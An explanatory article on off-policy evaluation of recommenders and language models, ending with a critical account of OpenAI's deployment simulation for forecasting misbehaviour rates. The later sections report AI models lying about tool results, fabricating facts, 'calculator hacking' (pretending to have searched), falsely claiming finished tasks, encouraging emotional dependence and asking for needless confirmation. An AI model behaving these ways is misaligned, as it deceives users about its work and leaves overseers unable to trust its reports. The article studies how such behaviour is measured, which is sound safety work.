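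The Japanese online marketplace Mercari used a fixed rule, based on predicted responses, to decide which customers got a coupon. Customers just either side of the dividing line are nearly alike, so comparing them shows the coupon's effect. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend this comparison to any candidate rule by assuming that the coupon has the same average effect on all kinds of customers. They predicted that sending more coupons would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. If the effect varies, their estimate applies only to customers near the line, so it suits a small shift in the rule better than an entirely new one.

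Malmir and colleagues average a model's click predictions for the ads each candidate would pick. A model trained on the log tends to be least accurate for ads the old system rarely showed, so they retrain it with more weight on logged impressions that resemble the candidates' choices. They identify these impressions by training a classifier to predict which policy produced an impression. If the classifier assigns a probability of 60% to a candidate and 20% to the old system, the impression is three times as typical of the candidate. Calculating this ratio doesn't require knowing any propensities.

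In Malmir and colleagues' simulations with low overlap, the reweighted model picked the best candidate in 81% of trials, compared with 67% for an ordinary model. With high overlap, the figures were 98% and 96%. They also tried the reweighted model on five candidates that had each served a share of Meta's live traffic. Over 50 random subsamples of the data, it picked the best candidate 40% of the time and the ordinary model 36%, where guessing would give 20%. Adding a doubly robust correction raised the reweighted model's figure to 44%. All 50 subsamples come from the same five candidates, which were nearly tied. The estimated winner led the runner-up by only 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates belonged in a live test.

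They also propose a rule for making that decision. For each candidate, they measure the share of its impressions that the classifier considers very unlikely under the old system. If *M* is the largest possible outcome, then with unlimited data and a good model the loss from trusting the offline winner is at most

2 × *M* × (the largest such share among the candidates).

The factor of 2 allows the estimate to be too high for the chosen candidate and too low for the best one. More logging of the same kind does not shrink this term. The limit is very loose. Even in the high-overlap simulations, the share averaged about 12%, which guarantees only that the click rate is within 24 percentage points of the best. In the production test, trusting the offline winner lowered the click rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. A company that applied the rule literally would send almost every candidate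 to a live test.

Many recommenders cut a huge catalogue down to a shortlist and then choose from it. Introducing a new shortlisting stage guarantees poor overlap, because it adds items that the log cannot contain. Amazon researchers Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, assuming that a separate randomised policy has collected the data. Their simpler method evaluates only items on both the old and new shortlists. Their other method groups each new item with similar old items, applies the old items' outcomes to the whole group, and uses a prediction model to estimate the difference between the new and old items.

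They tested both on a fashion retailer's log by deleting 40 of its 80 items and estimating the click rate of a policy that used all 80. The typical error was about 0.13 percentage points for an ordinary doubly robust estimate, 0.075 for the version limited to shared items, and 0.070 for the version with groups. The simpler method therefore accounted for most of the gain. Nearly all of the remaining error was bias, which a longer log would not remove.

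A company can also choose the propensities before it collects data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how to choose them to minimise the later error in estimating a given candidate's performance. The company can require that users' experience stays close to normal during collection. The method works only if the engineers know roughly what the candidate will do before they start logging.

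### Reweighting a language model's replies

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the candidate gives each token of a logged reply 2% less probability than the old model did, a 500-token reply gets a weight of about 0.00004. Because the weights must average 1 in the long run, a few replies must have enormous weights, and a log of ordinary size may not include any of them.

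*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) provides the most direct test of reweighting on such replies. Five policies each answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous language models. The logging policy was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with different standing instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to give poor and confusing answers.

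GPT-5 scored every reply, and its scores served as the truth. The estimators used GPT-5's scores for between 5% and 100% of the replies, plus a score for every reply by GPT-4.1 nano, a judge that cost about a sixteenth as much. Calibrating the cheaper judge means using the replies with both scores to learn which GPT-5 score usually goes with a given GPT-4.1 nano score. The best version also accounted for reply length, because model judges tend to favour long answers.

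Each method's score was how often it put a pair of policies in the right order, averaged over many sample sizes and calibration budgets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised reweighting of logged replies | 38% |
| Reweighting with smoothed weights | 47% |
| Fresh replies, uncalibrated judge | 91% |
| Fresh replies, calibrated judge | 94% |
| Fresh replies plus reweighting (doubly robust) | 94% |

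Most of the advantage came from generating fresh replies, since even the uncalibrated judge got 91% of pairs right. Calibration mattered more for the scores themselves, because without it the 95% intervals never contained the true value. Adding the logged replies to the fresh ones did not help.

Smoothing the weights greatly increased the effective sample size but barely improved the ranking. The smoothed weights average 1 and depend only on the judge's score, either rising or falling as the score increases.

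| Candidate | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, smoothed | Logged replies typical of the candidate | Inflation of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9 times |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 61 times |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 24 times |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 38 times |

Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. Giving every reply a weight of 1 raises it to 100%, but the resulting estimate is just the old model's average score. Smoothing moves the weights closer to equal, but it cannot add replies that the candidate would write and the old model did not.

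Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the error that no reweighting of this kind can beat. They call a reply typical of the candidate if the candidate finds it no more surprising, token for token, than 90% of its own replies. Then

standard error ≥ (*σ* *α* / √(*β* *n*)) × √(1 + *χ*²).

Here *α* is the share of the candidate's replies that are typical, 90% by definition, and *β* is the share of the *n* logged replies that are typical. *σ* is the smallest random variation in the score of any typical reply, and *χ*² measures how differently the two models distribute their replies within the typical range. If *σ* were 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error from 4,961 replies would be about 0.003 without inflation. Inflated 24 to 61 times, it would be between 0.07 and 0.17, too large to detect the target difference of 0.02.

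They emphasize *β* most and recommend reweighting only when it is at least 70%. In their own results, though, *β* can explain only a small part of the inflation. For the larger model, which has the lowest *β*, *α*/√*β* is about 2. If the reported inflation is the product of the two factors, as the formula suggests, most of it comes from the mismatch within the typical range. The version with different instructions had the best coverage of the three altered policies but the worst inflation. Passing the 70% threshold may therefore not be enough to justify reweighting.

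Faulty probabilities made the estimates worse. To compute a weight, an engineer feeds a logged reply to each model and records the probability of every token. For the same model with a new seed, every weight should be 1, but the raw effective sample size was only 26%. Landesberg and Narayan used an outside hosting service, and they suspect differences in how it split text into tokens, along with small numerical variations between runs. They cannot separate these effects from poor overlap. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer such probabilities for their chat models. A developer evaluating its own model has better access to them, so it could fix much of this problem. Poor overlap would remain, and Landesberg and Narayan show that typical coverage shrinks exponentially as replies get longer.

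OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids the overlap problem by generating fresh replies. But no user has reacted to those replies, so a person or a model has to judge them. The 94% figure shows that a cheaper model can reproduce a more expensive model's ranking, which is a weaker result than predicting what people would think. The calibration can also fail for an unusual candidate. It overrated the deliberately unhelpful version by 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale, an error found by checking a sample of that version's replies against GPT-5.

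### Where reweighting may still work

Landesberg and Narayan allow that reweighting can work when outputs are short, when the candidate is almost identical to the old model, or when the policy only chooses among a few tools. A classifier that outputs "allow" or "block" has two actions, like the search page with two ads. The second condition, near-identity, is hard to meet. Changing the instructions given to the same model cut the raw effective sample size to 0.6%, and retraining a chatbot to alter its personality may well change its replies more than new instructions would.

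Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, used reweighting to evaluate how a health coach chose among eight actions. Each action combined a tool choice (web search, code, email or no tool) with a brief or detailed answer. They left the coach's language model unchanged and evaluated only these choices. Capping the weights at 50 affected at most 0.29% of them.

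A policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one. For users with low health literacy but high confidence in themselves, the same policy did worse on both task results and satisfaction. Good overlap made these estimates possible, but with seven users and 280 rated replies, neither finding is firm enough to support a decision. The interval around 0.304 runs from 0.001 to 0.524. The ranking also depends on how the parts of the score are weighted, since never using a tool came out ahead on both the unweighted task score and average satisfaction. The propensities also had to be estimated, which was the most damaging step in Li's benchmark.

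A newer proposal gives up on token probabilities and compares replies by meaning. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, consider a developer who has human ratings of an old model's replies and fresh, unrated replies from a new one. Model judges score both sets. The human ratings show how far the judges were off on each old reply, and the method uses these errors to correct the new model's average:

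estimate = (average judge score of the new replies) + Σ *w* × (human rating − judge score).

The sum runs over the old replies, and the weights add up to 1. A program turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then chooses the weights that make the old replies, as a group, match the new ones as closely as possible. An old reply that resembles many new ones gets a large weight. Two models may often say similar things while almost never writing the same sentence, so their replies overlap more in meaning than in exact wording.

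Xiang and colleagues tested this on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's replies to those of other models. Their estimate was off by 4.9 percentage points on average. Applying the judges' average error without reweighting was off by 8.6 points. A doubly robust estimate and plain reweighting, which both had to rely on estimated probability ratios, were off by 8.8 and 41 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a different set of replies, the new method's error averaged 10.3 points but varied a great deal between runs, while the doubly robust estimate's error averaged 12.5. With a cruder embedding based on word counts, the doubly robust estimate did slightly better than the new method in one of four comparisons and tied with it in another.

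Errors of 5 or 10 points are too large for comparing successive versions of one chatbot, which may differ by less. The method also assumes that a judge makes similar errors on replies with similar embeddings. A wrong dosage in an otherwise sound medical answer might barely change the embedding, but a human rater who noticed it would score the reply very differently. So far the method handles only single exchanges. It still needs fresh replies from the new model, so the old log is used only to correct the judges.

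## How well offline results predict live tests

Companies that run both offline evaluations and A/B tests can compare the results. An offline score may correctly predict how several candidates rank, whether a candidate beats the current version, or by how much. It can get one of these right and another wrong. If three candidates raise clicks by 1, 2 and 3% and the offline estimates are −2, −1 and 0%, the ranking is correct, but a company that trusted the estimates would test none of the candidates.

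### Studies where the results mostly agreed

*Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) compared the live results of 12 recommendation systems with estimates made from logs using several reweighting formulas. Each system had recommended playlists to about 1% of Spotify's users in the summer of 2018. The outcome was whether someone who saw a playlist streamed one of its tracks for at least 30 seconds. The 12 systems make 66 pairs, and random guessing would order half of them correctly on average.

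| Offline estimate | Pairs in the right order | Offline rank of the best live system |
|---|---|---|
| Weights capped at 100 | 67% | 7th |
| Small log of random choices, no cap | 70% | 6th |
| Weights capped at 1,000,000 | 71% | 4th |
| Weights capped at 100,000, self-normalised | 82% | 2nd |

Every formula correctly predicted that all 11 new systems would beat the baseline live. This was an easy test, because the smallest live gain was 17%. Even the best formula overestimated the average gain, predicting 111% when the live figure was 41%.

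Gruson and colleagues identified the best formula by looking at the live results, so a team that had to choose one in advance might have done worse. The confidence intervals would not have revealed a poor choice, because they left out the systematic error from capping the weights. With a cap of 100, nearly every difference between systems looked statistically significant, yet the system ranked first was the fourth-worst live. The best formula had much wider intervals, which left seven systems in contention for first place, including the five that performed best live. Spotify could try about 200 ideas a week offline but only about five live, so a reliable shortlist was more useful than a single winner.

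Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, reports that offline estimates agreed closely with live tests. Adyen's recommender adjusts the details of a payment request so that the customer's bank is more likely to approve it. Over a year of A/B tests, estimates from plain and self-normalised reweighting had a weekly correlation above 0.8 with the live results. Doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged, so it is stronger evidence that the estimates were in the right order than that they were the right size. Adyen used traffic where the system had chosen actions at random with known probabilities, and most of the noise disappeared once a log passed a million transactions.

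A model that predicted outcomes directly had a negative correlation with the live results, and the doubly robust estimate built on it had a correlation near zero. In theory, correct propensities should have protected the doubly robust estimate from bias. Egg calls the result paradoxical and suspects the prediction model is the cause.

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, compared offline metrics with live results at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, then gave five groups of users five different settings for two weeks. Their offline measure for clicks was recall, the share of the items people clicked next in the log that the recommender had placed in its top 20. A setting with 1% higher recall had about a 0.9% higher click rate, but the share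 of clicks that led to a purchase was about 0.2% lower. To predict units sold, they multiplied recall by the share of clicked top-20 items that customers then ordered. When the result was 1% higher, units sold were about 0.76% higher.

Recall doesn't measure how people would respond to items they never saw, but it still predicted the live results here. The five candidates were versions of one model, so the gaps in the log probably affected them about equally. The experiment covered 26.5 million impressions but tested only five settings of one parameter, and the 0.9% figure may not hold for a different kind of recommender.

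### Studies where they conflicted

*Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild* (Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues) compared two ways to choose the three titles that the Norwegian streaming service TV 2 suggests when a film or series ends. The existing recommender relied on each user's long-term tastes, while the new one mostly followed what other people had watched after the same title. In the offline test, which measured how high each recommender ranked the title that the user watched next, the new one scored about 41 times as high. In a live test in May 2024, the new one had a lower click rate, 1.65% against 1.73%.

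The 25 most popular titles accounted for more than half of all viewing time, and the new recommender favoured popular titles. This meant it could predict much of what viewers watched, but they may have found those titles without its help.

TV 2 values viewing more than clicks. People who clicked on the new recommender's suggestions watched at least half the video 26.7% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the old one. That is a 10% improvement per click but only about 5% per suggestion shown, and with roughly a million impressions, the 5% difference could be due to chance. The offline test was wrong about which recommender would get more clicks and perhaps right about which would get more viewing, but the 41-fold advantage it gave the new one did not predict the size of either difference.

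In *Comparing Offline and Online Evaluation Results of Recommender Systems* (2018), Rehorek, Biza and colleagues tested three recommenders on the video service Showmax. For the offline evaluation, they used Yahoo's method, which keeps only the events where the candidate's choice matches the logged one.

| Recommends titles that | Live click rate | Offline click rate |
|---|---|---|
| similar users watched | 6.21% | 1.26% |
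| have similar descriptions | 5.46% | 5.16% |
| have similar ratings | 3.84% | 3.69% |

The similar-users recommender did best in the live test but worst in the offline evaluation. Yahoo's offline method needs a log of random choices, but Showmax's log came from a production system almost identical to that recommender. The similar-users recommender therefore matched the log on easy and hard cases alike. The other two matched it mainly when very different methods agreed on a title, and such titles tended to be safe choices. Rehorek and colleagues give this explanation, but it seems incomplete. The production system had a live click rate of 6.06%, so a near-copy should have scored close to 6% on that system's log.

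Their replacement takes all recommendations that either matched the log or got a click, and computes the share that did both. The similar-users recommender scored 0.029, and the other two scored 0.022 each. But this formula gives higher scores to recommenders that resemble the production system, so a better recommender whose recommendations were very different would score badly. The best of these three happened to resemble the production system most.

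### Bias correction, metrics and past tests

Unlike Spotify and Adyen, TV 2 and Showmax did not use known propensities to correct for the old system's choices. The correction formula has to suit the logged data. Spotify's results varied a lot between formulas, and at Criteo the correlation between offline estimates and live results ranged from slightly negative to about 0.5, depending on the formula.

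The choice of metric also affects how well offline results predict live tests. In *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) studied a common score that adds up people's reactions to a ranked list, giving less credit to items further down. Researchers often normalise it by dividing each user's score by the best score possible for that user. Suppose recommender A earns 1 point from each of two users, while B earns nothing from the first and 2.5 from the second. B has the higher average, 1.25 against 1. If the best possible scores are 1 for the first user and 3.5 for the second, normalising reverses the order, with averages of 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B.

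On a short-video platform, the plain score's day-to-day correlation with live results reached 0.98, while the normalised score's correlation was negative in every setting. Both scores still correctly rated the new policy above the old one in all 20 comparisons. However, those comparisons covered four kinds of reaction on five days of one experiment, and the new policy was better every time, so a score that approved every new policy would have done equally well.

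A more accurate click model can still do harm once it joins ad auctions. Malmir, Nassif and colleagues (2026), in *Impression Share Prediction*, explain that a new model at Meta may shift impressions from valuable kinds of ad to less valuable ones. They tried to predict these shifts with data on 150 candidate models. The closest match to offline evaluation was predicting the shifts for unfamiliar candidates in their first hour live. In that test, a predictor that used only current conditions did 20.5% worse than always guessing the historical average. One that also used the previous two hours of auction data did 22.1% better than that guess.

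A company can find out which formula and metric suit its system only by checking them against past live tests, and it may not have many. A random ranking of three recommenders will be correct one time in six. If an offline check correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 8 of 10 past tests, its true success rate could be from 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the range is 71% to 87%.

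Live results are noisy too. At Adyen, 58% of A/B tests were flat or inconclusive. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, based on 2,766 website experiments, estimates that 18 to 25% of effects significant at the 5% level were not real. So when offline and live results disagree, the live result is sometimes the wrong one.

### The offline check as a screening test

A medical test for a rare disease produces many false alarms even if it is fairly accurate, and an offline check has the same problem when good candidates are rare. Suppose 100 out of 300 candidates are good, and the check passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the others. Then 80 good candidates and 60 others go on to a live test, so 57% of those that pass are good. In general, if *g* is the share of candidates that are good, *s* the share of good ones that pass and *f* the share of others that pass,

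share of good candidates among those that pass = *g* *s* / (*g* *s* + (1 − *g*) *f*).

One in three is optimistic for *g*. GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth* collects published success rates of live experiments, including figures for Microsoft and Bing from papers by Ron Kohavi, who worked on experiments at both. Lenny Distilled's *Most experiments fail* quotes him as saying that 92% of experiments at Airbnb failed.

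| Company or product | Ideas that succeeded live | Good candidates among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 57% |
| Bing | 15% | 32% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 23% |
| Airbnb | 8% | 19% |

Companies count successes differently. These ideas had also seemed promising enough to test live, so the success rates for unscreened ideas may be even lower.

Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) cites a Microsoft estimate that about a third of ideas help, a third have no effect and a third make things worse. If the offline check passes useless and harmful ideas equally often, about 21% of the candidates that reach users are harmful, compared with about a third of all ideas. Live tests are still needed to catch many harmful ideas.

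When good ideas are rare, reducing wrong approvals helps most. At a 10% success rate, passing all the good candidates instead of 80% would raise the share of passing candidates that are good (the last column) only from 23% to 27%. Passing 10% of the others instead of 30% would raise it to 47%. Like Criteo's researchers, Egg still prefers a lenient check because missing an improvement is worse than wasting an A/B test.

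The same formula applies to the live test. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use it to correct the common belief that a result significant at the 5% level has a 5% chance of being false. A change with no effect produces a significant result 5% of the time, but only half of those results look like improvements, so *f* is 2.5%. If 10% of ideas are good and the test detects 80% of them, 22% of the apparent wins are false. If offline screening first raised the share of good ideas to 23%, about 10% of the apparent wins would be false, provided the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both count clicks and the clicks are misleading, a bad candidate can pass both.

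### Choosing the best of many candidates

A candidate's offline score is its true result plus some error, and the error in the highest score is probably positive. Suppose 200 candidates all have the same 5% click rate as the current version, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. On average, the highest score will be about 5.55%. Scores from a single log share some of their errors, which makes the effect smaller.

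If the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When true gains and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected real part is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²),

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true gains and *σ* is the standard error. If *τ* is 0.1 points and *σ* is 0.2, only a fifth of the lead is real. The best of 200 would appear to gain about 0.61 points and would really gain about 0.12. The company is right to pick it but should not expect 0.61. Scoring the winner again on a fresh log removes the luck, but not any error that the method makes every time.

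Small live tests exaggerate effects in the same way, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, rechecked an experiment with 919 visits in which rounding button corners had raised clicks by 55%. In three new tests with at least 1.9 million users each, the increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant. They report that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search raised conversion by 6% in total, and that the average successful one raised it by 0.3%.

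An offline estimate has to be accurate to a fraction of a percent to get even the sign right for a change that small. Spotify's live gains ranged from 17% to 56%, so correctly predicting their sign is little evidence that offline methods can be that accurate.

### Keeping a record of forecasts

A company can learn how far to trust its offline scores by recording each forecast before the live test and adding the result afterwards. Each entry should include the estimate and its interval, the metric, the formula, and the number of candidates compared. After enough tests, the team can count how often its forecasts ranked the candidates correctly and how often they correctly predicted a gain or a loss. It can also adjust the size of future forecasts. Spotify's best formula overstated the average gain by a factor of about 2.7, so a team using it could start by dividing its forecasts by 2.7.

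The team has to keep its record of offline and live results up to date, because the relationship between them can change as the system does. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) simulated eleven recommenders in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* and found that improvements in offline scores brought diminishing returns in use. How the recommenders ranked also depended on how much data they started with.

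Companies normally don't run live tests on candidates that fail the offline check, so they can't tell how many good ones they reject. They can find out by occasionally testing a few rejects chosen at random. This carries little risk for playlists, but it would be reckless for an AI model that failed a check for dangerous behaviour.

AI developers also have fewer releases to learn from. OpenAI has compared some of its forecasts with how its models behaved after release. But it made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace it would get only about five comparisons a year for any one behaviour.

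## Rerunning logged conversations through a new language model

OpenAI made the forecasts that it has checked against released models by feeding logged conversations to a new model and grading its responses. Bottou and colleagues, who call this technique replaying, say it is valid only if engineers know how to repeat every step between the thing they change and the thing they measure. If they don't know one of the steps, they have to reweight the logged outcomes instead.

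Both situations arise on a search page. Bing could use last week's queries, ads and bids to rerun the auctions with a new click model. It could then count exactly how many ads would have appeared at the top of each page, but not how many clicks they would have received.

Reweighting requires only the probabilities that the change affects, because the others cancel out of the ratio. Rerunning doesn't require propensities or overlap, so it avoids the problem that makes reweighting fail for a language model's replies.

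Rerunning logged conversations can show how a new model would reply, just as rerunning an ad system can show how many ads it would put on a page. It can't show how users would react, just as it can't show whether they would click. A developer can therefore learn how often a model would invent a source, but not how often a user would believe it. When a model searches the web or edits a file, its next step depends on what comes back, which the developer may or may not be able to reproduce.

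### Deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's method in five steps.

1. Sample. OpenAI picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discards the rest.
2. Regenerate. The candidate writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
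3. Audit. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze and forecast. For each misbehaviour on the list, engineers fix a grader, which is a model with written instructions for recognising it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Check. If the company releases the candidate, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the rates.

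Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then asked for cheaper hotels. GPT-5.4 would receive both requests and GPT-5.2's answer to the first, then write its own answer to the second. Because GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier answers, a habit of GPT-5.4's that builds up over twenty exchanges might not show. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. The method also doesn't account for how users adapt to a new model.

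Freezing the graders means that a change in the measured rate can't come from a change in the grading. But the final check then only tests whether OpenAI predicted the grader's flags. A grader that overlooks half of a model's lies before release will probably overlook about half after it too, so the forecast will look accurate.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. More than half came from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out conversations from business customers and programming tools, and any with an attached file, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

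GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour against what the developer or user intended, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The misalignment list is a refined version of the one in the project's precursor, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, which Williams, Raymond and Carroll posted in December 2025.

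### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already had a test for disallowed content that used difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on nine kinds of content at three releases, or 27 cases in all. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

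The methods gave different answers in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremist content. No model had produced extremist content on the difficult prompts, so that test could not detect a change, and Williams and colleagues counted the ties as errors. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7, a difference too small to establish much with so few cases. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about what guessing would achieve.

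A developer can see in advance which rates the simulation predicts will change a lot, but not which ones really will. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. That is still good, and it is closer to the accuracy a release team could count on.

### Predicting the rate

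The simulation also predicts a rate for each behaviour. The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worse ones, in occurrences per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" is OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
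|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. The last row shows the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21. A team relying on the forecast would have expected the problem in that row, fabricated facts and emotional dependence to become less common, but all three became more common.

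OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, however, the median error works out at about 1.5 both for the simulation and for the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would continue unchanged. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. But a high correlation is easy to get, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others at every release. GPT-5.2's rates alone have a correlation of about 0.87 with GPT-5.4's.

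The main planned test compared the simulation with the assumption of unchanged rates. If a grader flags *K* of *N* real replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the penalty for that behaviour is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

The penalty is lowest on average when *p* is the true rate. The simulation had a lower penalty than the unchanged rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Williams and colleagues reversed the signs of the 20 behaviours' results in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did (a p-value of 0.66), so the test provides no evidence of an overall gain.

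Common behaviours affect this average most. The gain from the good forecast on tool lies almost exactly offset the loss from the bad one on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. Even with calculator hacking excluded, the forecast of unchanged rates would still score slightly better overall.

The simulation had a smaller error than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference is automatic, because the old rate is bound to predict well where little changed. Still, a release team worries most about the behaviours that change a lot, and 8 out of 11 is a reasonable reason to run the simulation alongside the old rates.

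### When OpenAI made the forecasts

Preregistering a study means filing its predictions and planned tests before seeing the results. OpenAI filed its GPT-5.4 predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's announcement calls the predictions preregistered. The paper's appendix explains that the team made the predictions evaluated in the paper without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before deployment.

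After looking at the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the rates implied by the difficult prompts, and correcting them strengthened the rival method. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. Both corrections made the simulation compare less favorably with the alternatives, and the team published the *p*-values at every stage.

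| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts that OpenAI made before the model was public, as a release team would have to, did not significantly beat either alternative. The last figure in the table falls just under the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all this, a safeguard that few of the commercial comparisons in the previous section had.

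### Finding misbehaviour nobody had listed

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT over the period. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have caught the behaviour before release. They tested this in hindsight and on only one case, which was easy to catch because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

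For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations they sampled, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. But this calculation holds only if the audit detects every new behaviour that occurs at least 10 times, and the only evidence that it does is the calculator hacking case.

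### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people have started to ask for different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, once they had some. Write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it continues its own, and *r*(5.4) for the real rate. Then

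*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The left side is the full error. Only the conversations differ in the first bracket, and only the environment differs in the second. The two errors can partly cancel each other.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real product, which it has since fixed. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can repair their own software but can't control what users ask.

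The repair may not be complete. For the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and still found a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some of the errors could have been noise, but several were too large. OpenAI therefore ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 through the same simulation and compared the two simulated rates, so that any distortion affecting both models equally would cancel out. A distortion that affects only the new model, perhaps because it uses a tool differently, would remain.

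The smaller error, which comes from changes in conversations, also depends on how much a release changes. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products used in similar ways, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities. Recent conversations are probably best even so, because the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's adjustments to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that weekly variation.

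### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other computers. A developer usually can't recreate all those systems as they were when the conversation was logged. The developer could give the candidate model access to the live systems, but then it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

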